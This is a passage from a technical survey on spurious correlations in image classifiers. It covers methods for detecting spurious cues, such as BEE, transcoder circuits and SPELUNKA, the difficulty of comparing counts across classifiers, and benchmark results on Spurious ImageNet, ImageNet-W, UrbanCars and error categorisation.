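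A person then examines the ten directions and marks one as spurious only if the generated image mainly shows something outside the class, the five training images with the highest α consistently show the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly fall outside the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. The first person marked 337 directions as spurious, and a second person removed the ones they disagreed with, leaving 322.

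Neuhaus and colleagues examined twice as many candidates per class as Moayeri and colleagues but accepted about half as many, largely because their requirements were stricter. Moayeri and colleagues' neuron method aimed to find any spurious cue, including harmless ones, so it mainly required the heatmap to fall outside the object. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied their own analysis to Moayeri and colleagues' network with the weaker requirements, they found more spurious features than the neuron method had.

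The shorter list includes spurious features that the longer one misses. Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of their classes for a test set, and the neuron method had reported no spurious feature in 46 of them, including hummingbird. Principal component analysis presumably misses some features too. If every picture of a fish showed about the same amount of water, the water's contribution would be part of the class average and hardly vary between pictures, so no principal component would represent it.

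Both reference models also have low accuracy by current standards. Neuhaus and colleagues' robust network has a top-1 accuracy of 57.4% on ImageNet and Singla and Feizi's has 57.9%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 can reach about 80%. The two best-known counts therefore describe classifiers far less accurate than the ones people would want to compare. Running either method in full on a state-of-the-art classifier would first require a robust version of it, which would be a different classifier.

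### Comparing class weights with words

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEE, which replaces the human annotators with language models and can name cues in words. BEE relies on CLIP, which encodes images and text in the same space. A classifier built on CLIP's encodings has a list of weights for each class, and BEE can compare that list directly with the encoding of a phrase such as "firemen".

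The method first builds a vocabulary by automatically captioning the training images and extracting key phrases from the captions. A language model and WordNet then remove phrases that refer to one of the classes. The remaining phrases are candidates for spurious cues, so what counts as spurious effectively depends on what the language model and WordNet remove.

Păduraru and colleagues then train a single layer on CLIP's image encodings, starting from the encodings of the class names. During training, the weights for "fire truck" move away from the words "fire truck" and toward whatever helps to recognise the class in ImageNet. If w_k is the final list of weights for class k and M(c) is the encoding of phrase c, the score is

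s(k, c) = w_k · M(c) − min over all classes k′ of w_k′ · M(c).

Suppose "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 with the fire truck weights, and its lowest similarity with any class is 0.05. Its score for fire truck is then 0.25. A phrase with similarities between 0.18 and 0.20 for every class would never score more than 0.02. Subtracting the minimum removes phrases that fit all classes about equally well, but it keeps a phrase that fits many classes if its similarity with at least one other class is much lower. "Green grass" could therefore score highly for dozens of grazing animals.

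The remaining step is to decide how many phrases to keep. BEE sorts a class's phrases by score, smooths the resulting curve with a moving average, and draws a straight line from its first point to its last. It cuts the list where the curve is furthest below the line. With scores of 10, 9, 3, 2 and 2 and no smoothing, the line passes through 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. The curve is furthest below the line at the third phrase, where the gap is 3 points, so BEE keeps the first three phrases.

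This rule adapts to each class, but it makes the count a poor measure of how much a classifier has learned. If another classifier's weights leaned half as far toward every phrase, its scores would be 5, 4.5, 1.5, 1 and 1, and the rule would still keep three. As written, the formula also returns at least one phrase for every class, including a class with no spurious association. (Păduraru and colleagues do report one class without any, blond hair in a collection of celebrity photographs, so their procedure presumably includes a condition that the formula leaves out.)

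The ranking seems more informative than the count, because some of the phrases near the top identify real weaknesses. For instance, the classifier labels most generated pictures of a peafowl with firemen as "fire truck". Other ImageNet classifiers also make mistakes on these pictures, but their error rates vary widely.

For ImageNet, the reference model is a layer trained on one version of CLIP, ViT-L/14. BEE would be easy to repeat with other image encoders, unlike the searches that rely on human labels. Preparing the ImageNet captions takes 12 hours but only has to be done once, and training the layer takes about two minutes for each additional encoder. Păduraru and colleagues ran BEE with four encoders on Waterbirds, a benchmark that mostly shows waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. They used the phrases to write better prompts and reported the resulting accuracy, but did not compare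 how many associations each encoder had. An ordinary ResNet-50 would be harder to include because it has no matching text encoder.

### Concept circuits in a vision transformer

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) look for spurious associations in the connections between a vision transformer's layers. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the transformer's computation. The transcoder has 6,144 units but can use only a few at a time, which pushes each unit toward representing a recognisable concept, such as wheels or windows.

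The transcoder's weights also determine how strongly one unit feeds into another, regardless of the image. Each unit has one list of weights for what it reads and others for what it writes to later layers. The strength of the connection from unit s to unit t is the dot product of s's write weights and t's read weights, summed over the layers between them.

To examine a class, Chen and colleagues find the unit with the most influence on its logit. For every unit that feeds into it, they compare the strength of the connection with how often the two units are active in the same picture. The pictures show the class and come from ImageNet and two other collections, so that patterns specific to ImageNet don't dominate. When the connection is strong, they call the concept causal if the units are often active together and spurious if they rarely are.

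For an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16, this method finds that graffiti is a spurious cue for "freight car" and a bird feeder is one for "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both, and it's encouraging that such a different method produced the same results. But the rule assumes that spurious cues are rare outside the training data. Water would appear behind most fish in any collection of photographs, so the rule would classify it as causal. It could also classify a real part of an animal, such as the underside of a starfish, as spurious if photographs seldom show it.

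Chen and colleagues tested the connection strengths on 50 random ImageNet classes. For this test, they weighted each connection by how often its two units were active together. Replacing the activations of the ten most important concepts for each class with their averages reduced the transformer's accuracy from 70% to 44%. Doing the same to random concepts reduced it only to 66%. So the strengths identify concepts the transformer relies on. The test did not measure whether the method separates spurious concepts from core ones.

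The method uses statistics to decide which concepts are spurious, but people still have to look at pictures to work out what each unit represents. Chen and colleagues built transcoders for three models, so the associations could be counted separately for each, but their main text gives neither a total nor a numerical threshold between strong and weak connections. The transcoder also captures attention, the mechanism by which image patches exchange information, only indirectly. This could matter for spurious cues, because attention may carry information about a feeder to the patches that show the bird.

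### Testing what a model ranks first

SPELUNKA (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses only the model's outputs. It applies to image search, where a model such as CLIP ranks pictures by how well they match a word. The method checks whether a feature is more common among the top-ranked pictures than in the whole collection.

A captioning model describes every picture, and a language model extracts objects and descriptions from the captions. The program merges near-synonyms such as "TV" and "television" and ignores anything that appears fewer than ten times. For each remaining object or description, it calculates a shift, which is the percentage of top-ranked pictures that contain it minus the percentage of all pictures that do. If 24% of the top-ranked pictures and 12% of all pictures contain a smile, the shift is 12 points.

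Some shifts will occur by chance, so Parent and colleagues draw 1,000 random samples from the data with replacement and recalculate the shift each time, a method called the bootstrap. They report an association if the resulting 95% interval excludes zero and the shift is at least 5 points. This is the only one of the five methods with a statistical test for each association.

The captions will contain mistakes, but Parent and colleagues show that these needn't reverse an association. Suppose the captioner mentions an entity in a share a of the pictures that contain it and in a share b of those that don't. If the captioner is equally reliable on top-ranked and other pictures, the expected shift in the captions is (a − b) times the true shift, which has the same sign whenever a is larger than b. Mistakes can still change how many associations are counted. With a = 80% and b = 5%, a true shift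 of 6 points shrinks to 4.5 and falls below the minimum, so the association is missed, although a better captioner would have found it.

Parent and colleagues ran the procedure separately on five image–text models: three versions of CLIP, AIMv2 and SigLIP. For the word "person" and a collection of face photographs, 20 entities passed both requirements in at least one model. Counting each model's associations separately, they could check 15 in a second collection, and 14 had the same direction there. Of the 15, seven were in AIMv2, three, two and one were in the CLIP versions, and two were in SigLIP.

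These are actual counts for different models from one procedure, though they cover only a subset of the associations with a single search word. They don't show whether more accurate models have fewer associations, since the search task has no right answers to measure accuracy against. Many of the entities, such as "smiling" or "Asian woman", also describe the person in the picture. Associations with them may reveal an unfair bias, but they aren't spurious in the sense of linking to something outside the object. SPELUNKA leaves that judgement to whoever reads the results.

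### Why the totals are hard to compare

| Method | Candidates | Who or what decides | Classifier searched for the published ImageNet results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi; Moayeri and colleagues | 5 neurons per class | crowd workers | one robust ResNet-50 |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 10 directions per class | two people | another robust ResNet-50 |
| Păduraru and colleagues | phrases from captions | a language model, WordNet and a cut-off rule | one layer on CLIP ViT-L/14 |
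| Chen and colleagues | units of a transcoder | connection strength and co-activation | one ViT-B/16 |
| Parent and colleagues | entities from captions | an interval and a minimum shift | none; five models on other collections |

Even if everyone agreed on one of these methods, its totals could differ between classifiers for reasons unrelated to what they had learned.

The vocabulary is one such reason. BEE's phrases for waterbirds include "water", "lake" and "pond", which a person looking at heatmaps would probably record as one cue. Merging synonyms helps, but the total then depends on the similarity threshold someone chooses. A vocabulary made from captions will also lack cues that captions rarely mention, such as a faint watermark or the blur of a cheap camera.

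A detector may also track something other than the cue it is named for. *Probing the Probes* (2025) studies linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in a network's internal activations. These probes are often highly accurate even though they rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. A probe for "feeder" might respond to red plastic or blurred gardens. If a researcher uses it to decide whether a classifier has learned about feeders, the count will include mislabeled associations and perhaps some that don't exist.

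Thresholds cause a different problem, because the same threshold can be strict for one classifier and lenient for another. Some detectors flag a cue when changing it moves the class's logit by more than a fixed amount. Doubling all of a network's logits doesn't change its top-ranked class, and therefore its top-1 accuracy, but it doubles the effect of every cue, so more cues exceed the threshold. A network that produces larger logits will therefore appear to have more spurious associations.

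Running many tests can also inflate the count. If a detector checks 1,000 classes against 500 concepts, it runs 500,000 tests. If each test has a 0.1% chance of a false positive, the detector will report about 500 associations in a classifier that has none. This is more than the 322 that Neuhaus and colleagues found in their network.

False positives also make differences between classifiers look smaller. Suppose the same detector finds 80% of the spurious associations a classifier has learned. It would count about 740 for a classifier with 300 of them and about 620 for one with 150, so halving the number of associations lowers the count by only 16%. A stricter threshold would remove most of the false positives but miss more of the weaker real associations. If no associations existed, SPELUNKA's 95% intervals would produce about 25,000 false positives in 500,000 tests, before the 5-point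 minimum removed some of them. Estimating the much wider intervals that so many tests require would also take more than 1,000 bootstrap samples.

It's also unclear how to count a cue that several classes share. One neuron in the network that Moayeri and colleagues studied responds to flowers, which are a core feature for "daisy" but a spurious one for "monarch butterfly", so a cue is spurious only relative to a class. The 5,000 pairs come from at most 2,048 neurons, so many neurons must appear under more than one class. If a classifier links twigs to 40 kinds of bird, this could count as 40 associations or as one cue. Suppose a better classifier drops 30 of these links but learns five new cues, each for one class. The number of associations falls from 40 to 15, while the number of distinct cues rises from one to six.

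### How the classifier's quality affects the search

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* describes a detector that edits pictures with StyleGAN, an image generator with thousands of internal settings, many of which control a single visible attribute such as glasses, eyebrows or lighting. The detector finds the settings that the classifier's logit is most sensitive to and changes them one at a time. If the logit moves by more than a threshold, a vision-language model classifies the attribute as relevant or irrelevant to the task, and irrelevant attributes count as spurious. Changing the eyebrows or the sunlight in a portrait reduced a glasses classifier's confidence and sometimes changed its prediction.

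Under the paper's definition, an attribute is spurious if even one pair of pictures shows a large enough difference. The number of spurious attributes can therefore only grow as the detector tries more pictures, so a comparison would have to use the same number of pictures for every classifier. The edits are also imperfect. StyleGAN's best internal space scores 0.75 on a scale of how well the settings separate different attributes, and changing someone's glasses may slightly alter the shading around them. The researchers treat such cases as relevant changes, which makes their search for spurious attributes more conservative.

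A classifier that guesses at random has no spurious associations, because a classifier must learn something about the pictures of hummingbirds before it can associate feeders with them. As a classifier improves from random guessing, its number of spurious associations could well rise at first, and fall only later, if at all. A study that included very weak classifiers might then find that more accurate classifiers tend to have more spurious associations, even if the best classifiers had fewer than the good ones.

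A detector based on changed answers can also overcount spurious cues in a weak classifier. If a network can't distinguish two breeds of terrier, many irrelevant changes to the picture may switch its answer from one to the other, and the detector could record each of them as a spurious cue.

Classifiers can also differ in the kind of cue they rely on. In the tests reported in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, fully fine-tuned convolutional networks tended to depend on local cues, such as traits that often accompany the target, while weakly supervised transformers depended more on global cues, such as changes in the surroundings. The two groups differ in both training and architecture, so the result doesn't show which is responsible.

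Such differences matter because a search of one reference model misses associations that only other classifiers have. Suppose two classifiers each have 20 spurious associations, with none in common. If researchers search the first and test both for the associations they find, they will count 20 in the first and none in the second. Searching the second would reverse the result. The published searches of robust networks may therefore make recent classifiers look less reliant on spurious associations than they are, since these classifiers could have replaced the old associations with new ones that nobody has looked for.

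### What a fair count would need

A fair comparison would search every classifier for cues and combine them into one list before testing any of them, so that all the classifiers are tested on the same classes, cues and pictures. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search a classifier that exposes only its output probabilities. A program generates a picture from a text prompt, records the classifier's probability for a chosen class, and has language models revise the prompt to raise that probability. It repeats these steps until it has a ranked list of words that activate the class. The method works with any architecture and needs no training data, but it returns a fixed number of words per class, so researchers would still need a separate test to decide which words to count.

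That test should use a measure that is comparable across classifiers, which a change in the logit is not. The share of pictures on which adding the cue changes the predicted class is better, though it favours accurate classifiers because a confident correct answer is harder to overturn. This share measures reliance, so a count based on it would only be the number of times reliance exceeds some level. Reporting the count at several levels would make sense, since one classifier could have more weak associations and another more strong ones.

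People would have to decide which cues belong to the object without knowing which classifier produced them. They would also have to decide in advance whether "lake" and "pond" count as one cue. The study should report the number of distinct cues as well as the number of pairs, because one can rise while the other falls.

The researchers could estimate false positives by including cues that no classifier could have learned from its training data, such as an invented symbol. They could estimate how many real associations the test misses by planting some. For example, they could add a small coloured mark to a fifth of the training pictures in each of 50 classes, train every classifier on them, and see how many of the 50 links the test finds. If it found 45 in an accurate classifier and 20 in a weak one, they would need to correct the raw counts before comparing them. The weak classifier might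 also have failed to learn some of the links, so they would have to check its response to the marks directly.

Finally, they would need to train each architecture several times. Two copies of the same network that start from different random weights may not learn exactly the same associations, so a gap of 40 associations between two architectures might be no larger than the gap between two runs of the same one.

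## Showing classifiers the cue without the object

Once a search has found an association in one classifier, testing other classifiers for it is much easier. Researchers collect pictures that show the cue but not the object, such as a feeder with no hummingbird, and record how each classifier responds. This measures how much each classifier relies on the cues in pictures where relying on them can only hurt accuracy. It can't count a classifier's associations, because every classifier is tested on the same short list of cues.

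### How Spurious ImageNet scores a classifier

Neuhaus and colleagues built the dataset Spurious ImageNet from 100 of the 322 cues they had found by analysing a robust ResNet-50. Each cue came from a different class, and they gathered 75 photographs per cue, mostly from the 9 million in OpenImages. They ranked the OpenImages photographs by α, the amount by which a cue raises the robust network's logit for the class, and worked down from the top. They included a photograph if two people agreed that it showed the cue without the object and at least two of four classifiers (the robust ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B) still assigned it to the class.

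The score for each class, the AUC, compares these photographs with ImageNet's validation images of the class. For hummingbirds, it is the share of random pairs, each with one photograph of a feeder and one of a hummingbird, in which the classifier gives the hummingbird photograph the higher probability of "hummingbird". A classifier that ignores feeders should score close to 1, and one that can't tell the two kinds of photograph apart scores 0.5. The overall score is the mean over the 100 classes.

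A classifier can get a perfect score of 1 and still label every feeder "hummingbird". This would happen if it gave every feeder a probability of 0.90 and every real hummingbird 0.99. The score also depends on how well the classifier recognises the bird. Suppose two classifiers give every feeder a probability of 0.2, but one gives more than 0.2 to 98% of hummingbirds and the other to only 85%. They score 0.98 and 0.85, although they respond to feeders in the same way. If the score rises with accuracy, some of the rise will come from better recognition of the object, and the published averages don't show how much.

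### Scores against accuracy

Neuhaus and colleagues scored 25 networks trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes. The two robust networks were far weaker than the rest, with top-1 accuracy below 58%, and scored 0.630 and 0.651. The most accurate network, a transformer called VOLO-D5, had 87.1% accuracy and the best score, 0.882. The rank correlation between accuracy and score is 0.64 across all 25 networks and 0.54 without the two robust ones.

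More accurate classifiers tend to score higher, but there are clear exceptions. A ResNet-50 with 81.2% accuracy scores 0.851, while a ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same design, has 82.8% accuracy and scores 0.748. ConvNeXt-L has 84.8% accuracy but scores only 0.803, below the 0.851 of DeiT3-S, a small transformer with 81.4% accuracy. Neuhaus and colleagues saw no clear pattern by architecture.

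Pretraining on ImageNet-21k makes a more consistent difference. The comparison includes ten architectures both with and without this pretraining, and these are six of them.

| Network | ImageNet only: top-1 | Score | With ImageNet-21k: top-1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 0.850 | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| DeiT3-S | 81.4% | 0.851 | 83.1% | 0.845 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 | 87.0% | 0.910 |
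| EfficientNetV2-L | 85.7% | 0.851 | 86.8% | 0.893 |
| DeiT3-L | 85.8% | 0.863 | 87.7% | 0.895 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 86.6% | 0.867 | 88.7% | 0.919 |

Nine of the ten improve, and the average gain is 0.055. Accuracy also rises, by about 2 points on average, but that doesn't seem to explain the better scores. A plain ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k is only 81.8% accurate and scores 0.881, practically the same as VOLO-D5, which is more than 5 points more accurate but was trained without the extra data. Of the 22 networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, 21 score at least 0.877, compared with only one, VOLO-D5, of the 25 trained on ImageNet alone.

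The likely reason is that ImageNet-21k labels some of the cues separately, such as flags as well as flagpoles. Neuhaus and colleagues tested this further by scoring some networks before their final training on the thousand classes, when they were still being trained to distinguish flags from flagpoles. Most scored higher at that stage. ConvNeXt-L fell from 0.943 to 0.910 after the final training, and a BEiTV2-L fell from 0.951, the best score in the study, to 0.921. Two Swin transformers instead rose from 0.808 and 0.820 to 0.877 and 0.898, which nobody has explained. For a few classes, including "flagpole" and "bakery", the score after the final training can still be as low as 0.5.

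The quantity of data matters less. Pretraining ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet-21k's 14 million labelled images raised its score from 0.803 to 0.910. A version that began as a CLIP model, trained on 2 billion captioned web images, was at least as accurate but scored only 0.858 or 0.879, depending on input image size. A ResNet-50 trained with the help of 100 million unlabelled photographs scored 0.804, below the 0.851 of the one trained without them, and was also 2 points less accurate. But an EfficientNet-B5 that learned from 300 million extra images rose from 0.829 to 0.924.

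### Removing a cue's contribution

Neuhaus and colleagues offer a direct way to check whether classifiers need these cues for their accuracy, called SpuFix. They subtract α from the class's logit whenever α is positive and leave the rest of the network unchanged. For a different network, they find the direction in its features that varies most closely with α over the class's training images, and subtract that direction's positive contribution instead.

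On the robust ResNet-50, this raises the score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. Its score is then higher than that of the unmodified ResNet-101, which is 26 points more accurate. VOLO-D5's score rises from 0.882 to 0.907 and ConvNeXt-L's from 0.803 to 0.819, with no change in accuracy for either. So a classifier can rely much less on at least these hundred cues with little or no loss of benchmark accuracy. Benchmark accuracy must put very little pressure on a network to drop such cues or to keep them.

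The team had used the same α to select the test photographs, so the test could be circular. They then chose 30 more by hand, without using any network, showing feeders, canals with buildings, and US flags. The robust ResNet-50 assigned the associated class ("hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole") to 21 of the 30 before the change and to 7 after it.

### Firemen and a peafowl

Neuhaus and colleagues found photographs of bees on a feeder that four classifiers labelled "hummingbird", although the bees are plainly visible and "bee" is an ImageNet class. Păduraru and colleagues tested for this kind of error with generated images. They took cues identified with BEE, which compares class weights with phrases, and used the image generator FLUX.1-dev to make pictures of each cue beside an object from an unrelated class. For example, they used the prompt "firemen and a peafowl" because BEE had linked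 firemen to the class "fire truck". They generated 1,000 pictures per prompt, checked by hand that the pictures matched the prompt, and generated another 1,000 of the object alone for comparison.

They then ran the pictures through many ready-made ImageNet classifiers. Almost all recognise the peafowl in every picture where it appears alone. When the firemen are also present, AlexNet, a network from 2012, is right 4.6% of the time, ResNet-50 30.1%, ViT-L/16 55.9% and Swin-B 81.5%.

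*MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how classifiers respond to rendered 3D scenes, lists ImageNet accuracy for the same versions of 15 of these networks, from AlexNet at 56.5% to ConvNeXt-Base at 84.1%. Across those 15, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the peafowl with firemen is 0.90. It is still 0.85 among the 12 with an ImageNet accuracy above 74%, so it isn't just due to a few old networks at the bottom. Because all 15 start from 100%, the drop in points gives the same ordering in reverse, and all three ways of stating reliance agree.

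They come apart on another prompt, which puts a Bernese mountain dog next to shrimp and pasta. (BEE had linked shrimp to "American lobster".)

| Network | ImageNet top-1 | Peafowl with firemen | Dog alone | Dog with shrimp | Drop for the dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 4.6% | 96.2% | 23.3% | 72.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 30.1% | 73.9% | 54.5% | 19.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.7% | 64.5% | 99.2% | 92.9% | 6.3 |
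| ViT-L/16 | 79.7% | 55.9% | 95.3% | 76.0% | 19.3 |
| Swin-B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 95.2% | 72.6% | 22.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 84.1% | 83.5% | 99.3% | 78.0% | 21.3 |

ResNet-50 and ViT-L/16 lose almost the same amount, 19.4 and 19.3 points, but ResNet-50 ends at 54.5% and ViT-L/16 at 76.0%. ViT-L/16 had nearly all of that lead before the shrimp were added, so comparing accuracy on the altered pictures alone would make it seem to rely on shrimp much less. The relative drops, 26% for ResNet-50 and 20% for ViT-L/16, suggest a larger difference in reliance than the point drops do, but a smaller one than the final accuracies do.

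Across the 15 networks, ImageNet accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.54 with accuracy on the dog with shrimp and −0.38 with the drop in points. The negative correlation depends on the three weakest networks, which have the three largest drops. Among the other 12, the correlation is +0.21, so the more accurate networks lose slightly more, if anything. With 12 networks and one prompt, a correlation this small is indistinguishable from zero.

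The drops are also harder to interpret for the dog. The generator draws a new dog for every picture, and a dog at a dinner table may sit at a different angle or take up less of the frame than a dog by itself. For RegNet-X 3.2GF, a convolutional network, accuracy rises from 62.1% to 69.4% when the shrimp appears. Shrimp is unlikely to help a network recognise a dog, so the two sets of pictures probably differ in other ways. The comparison across networks also reports only whether each answer was right. It counts "plate" and "American lobster" as equally wrong, though only "American lobster" supports the association that BEE found.

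Păduraru and colleagues tested 22 pairs of networks with the same architecture, one trained with an older recipe and the other with a newer one. In all 22 pairs, the newer version does better on the peafowl with firemen, often by a wide margin. ResNet-50, for example, goes from 30.1% to 80.1%. On the dog with shrimp, the newer version does better in 19 pairs. The newer versions are also more accurate on ImageNet, so these pairs fit the general trend, but they show that a different training recipe can remove most of this error without any change to the architecture.

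### The classifier in which the cues were found

BEE's reference model, the layer trained on CLIP ViT-L/14, doesn't fit the pattern at all. Its encoder is strong, reaching 76.5% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. But the model gets 5.3% of the peafowls right when firemen are present, about as few as AlexNet, and labels 93.4% of those pictures "fire truck". On the dog with shrimp it gets 10.6%, less than half of AlexNet's figure.

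This result doesn't show that the classifier relies on spurious cues as much as AlexNet does. Păduraru and colleagues chose firemen and shrimp because these cues scored highly for this classifier and then fooled it badly, and any classifier would do badly on a test built from its own mistakes. BEE's vocabulary for ImageNet has 368,170 phrases, and a similar search of AlexNet would presumably find many that fool AlexNet but not CLIP.

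Fresh pictures don't remove this selection effect, because the bias comes from choosing firemen over all the other cues one could have tested. The new pictures do rule out the possibility that the classifier failed by bad luck on a few unusual images, and 1,000 of them leave little doubt that it relies on firemen. The correlations above leave out the reference model to reduce the selection bias, but some may remain because networks that resemble that model may share its associations.

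Neuhaus and colleagues' results offer a rough check on how large the effect can be. Their robust ResNet-50 supplied the cues, ranked the photographs and had one of the four votes, and it has the lowest score of all, 0.630. The robust ResNet-50 that Singla and Feizi used had no role in the selection. It has nearly the same accuracy and scores 0.651, so being the reference model seems to have lowered the first network's score by only about 0.02 relative to the second. Two other voting classifiers also score about the same as non-voting models from their families. ConvNeXt-B scores 0.802 and the non-voting ConvNeXt-L scores 0.803, while EfficientNet-B5 scores about the same as the larger, non-voting EfficientNets. These results can't show whether the selection hardly matters in this dataset or lowers the scores of whole families together.

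The size of BEE's effect also depends partly on which generator made the pictures. Păduraru and colleagues repeated the peafowl test with images from ChatGPT-4o, 20 with a firefighter and 20 without. The reference model classified all of the plain images correctly but only half of those with a firefighter, and it labelled the rest "fire truck". With only 20 pictures, the margin of error is wide, roughly 27% to 73%, but it excludes the 5.3% from FLUX. They report the same result for real news photographs, so the association is clearly not an artefact of one generator.

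### A watermark and a cardboard box

Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), studied watermarks, a cue that isn't part of the scene itself. Many ImageNet training images for the class "carton", a cardboard box, have a Chinese watermark across the middle, usually with the name or contact details of a carton factory. None of the validation images do. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76% on ImageNet overall but only 48% on cartons, perhaps because it relies on the watermark.

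ImageNet-W tests this by laying a transparent line of Chinese characters over the centre of every validation image. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models tested, and every model lost at least 3.1 points. ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points, falling from 76.1% to 49.4%. The wording doesn't have to match the training images to have this effect.

The carton association explains only part of these losses. When the watermark appears, the average probability that ResNet-50 gives to "carton" rises by 7.6 points, while its accuracy falls by 26.7 points. For CLIP ViT-L/14 used zero-shot, that probability rises by 0.01 points and accuracy falls by 4.4. Changes in average probability and accuracy aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that much of the loss in accuracy comes from the text across the middle of the picture, which makes any object harder to recognise.

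Li and colleagues also recorded accuracy on the carton images alone, where the watermark should help a classifier that has learned to associate it with cartons. Adding the watermark raised accuracy for every model, by 26.7 points on average. This is good evidence for the association, because text that merely got in the way would have lowered accuracy.

| Model | Training images | ImageNet top-1 | Drop on all classes | Rise on cartons |
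|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9% | 8.7 | 34 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | 26.7 | 40 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 400 million with captions | 76.5% | 4.4 | 12 |
| RegNet | ImageNet | 80.8% | 14.1 | 32 |
| RegNet (SEER) | 1 billion, then ImageNet | 83.3% | 6.5 | 18 |
| ViT-H/14 (MAE) | ImageNet | 86.9% | 3.5 | 30 |
| ViT-H/14 (SWAG) | 3.6 billion, then ImageNet | 88.5% | 3.1 | 18 |

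More accurate models tend to lose less. Across the 19 models in the main comparison, the rank correlation between accuracy and overall drop is −0.58. But accuracy predicts an individual model's drop poorly. The first three models in the table have accuracies within a point of each other, yet they lose 8.7, 26.7 and 4.4 points.

The rise on cartons is more closely related to a model's training data than to its accuracy. It averages 36 points for the 11 models trained only on ImageNet's images and 16 points for the 8 trained on more. The ViT-H/14 trained with MAE, a method that makes a network reconstruct hidden patches of an image, is the second most accurate of the 19 and has one of the smallest overall drops. But it still associates the text with cartons, and its rise of 30 points is not far below that of the ViT-B/32, which is 11 points less accurate. The individual figures are somewhat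 uncertain because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a rise of 12 points is six photographs.

Even the zero-shot CLIP models show a rise, and they can't have learned the link from ImageNet. Li and colleagues also found watermarked photographs of cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train some CLIP models. Factories watermark their photographs before anyone collects them, so a larger collection from the same web contains the same correlation.

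### When one shortcut goes, another may grow

All of these tests examine one cue at a time. Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to test what happens to the other cues when a training method suppresses one. The task is to tell city cars such as sedans from country cars such as trucks. In training, 95% of the cars have a matching background and 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The two cues are independent, so both match in 90.25% of the training pictures and neither does in 0.25%.

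A normally trained ResNet-50 scores 97.6% on pictures with the same mixture. Its accuracy drops by 15.3 points when only the background is wrong, by 11.2 points when only the neighbouring object is wrong, and by 69.2 points when both are wrong, which is far more than the first two drops combined. A test that altered only the background would have made this network look fairly robust.

Li and colleagues then applied methods that balance the training data using labels for one of the cues. When one such method was given labels for the neighbouring object, it eliminated the loss in accuracy from a wrong neighbouring object, but the loss from a wrong background grew from about 15 points to 60. Labels for the background instead eliminated the background loss and raised the object loss from about 11 points to 36. This is the "Whac-A-Mole" of the paper's title. It makes sense because, once one easy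 cue is gone, the other becomes the easiest way for the network to get the right answer.

They report the same pattern on ImageNet, where they retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on altered images, but the evidence there is much weaker. Training with random watermarks cut the drop on ImageNet-W from 25.4 points to 5.8, while the background gap grew from 5.19 to 5.34, well within sampling error. Training on images with altered textures increased the rise on cartons from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three photographs. The trade-off is barely visible on ImageNet, which has thousands of weak cues, though it is large in the dataset built around two strong ones.

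It is not inevitable either. Li and colleagues trained several last layers on the same features, each with a different kind of image alteration, and another layer to set their weights for each picture. On UrbanCars, the accuracy drop with both cues wrong shrank from 69.2 points to 5.9, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than a point. On ImageNet, the watermark drop and the background gap both shrank, again with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the method requires someone to name the cues beforehand.

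Large pretrained models can show the trade-off even when nobody has tried to suppress a cue. One ViT-B/16 was pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, and then only its last layer was trained on ImageNet. Its accuracy is 81.9%, slightly above the 81.1% of the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone, and drops by 20 points instead of 50 on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. But its background gap is 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the ImageNet-only model. When Li and colleagues trained all of the pretrained model's layers on ImageNet, its accuracy rose to 85.3% and its background gap fell to 4.4 points.

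## Sorting errors by cause as accuracy rises

Pictures of feeders without hummingbirds show how classifiers behave on images that researchers chose to mislead them. Counting the ordinary errors caused by spurious cues requires going through a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet's validation images and working out what went wrong in each.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, sorted errors by hand for ViT-3B, a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters and 89.5% top-1 accuracy. They used 20,000 validation images to which experts had already added labels for other visible objects. A panel of five people reviewed the 676 apparent mistakes ViT-3B made on these images and decided that 298 were correct, unclear or the result of a bad label. The panel attributed 13.8% of the other 378 to spurious correlations. In one of these, ViT-3B predicted "desktop computer"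 for a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no computer. For a second model, Greedy Soups, the share was 12.9%.

Two models can't show a trend, and reviewing hundreds of errors by hand is slow. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* describes a program that sorts errors into similar categories, and applies it to 962 models.

### Ruling out causes in order

For every image where the model's answer differs from the ImageNet label, the program checks the possible causes from least to most serious and stops at the first that fits.

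| Step | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | overlapping classes | "tusker" for an African elephant |
| 2 | missing label | "barn" for a picture of an ox and a barn, labelled only "ox" |
| 3 | similar class | "cornet" for a French horn |
| 4 | similar object with no ImageNet class | "rock beauty", a fish, for a butterflyfish |
| 5 | unusual example of the class | "perfume" for an oddly shaped whistle |
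| 6 | spurious correlation | "ski" for a ski mask in the Alps, with no skis |
| 7 | unexplained | none of the above |

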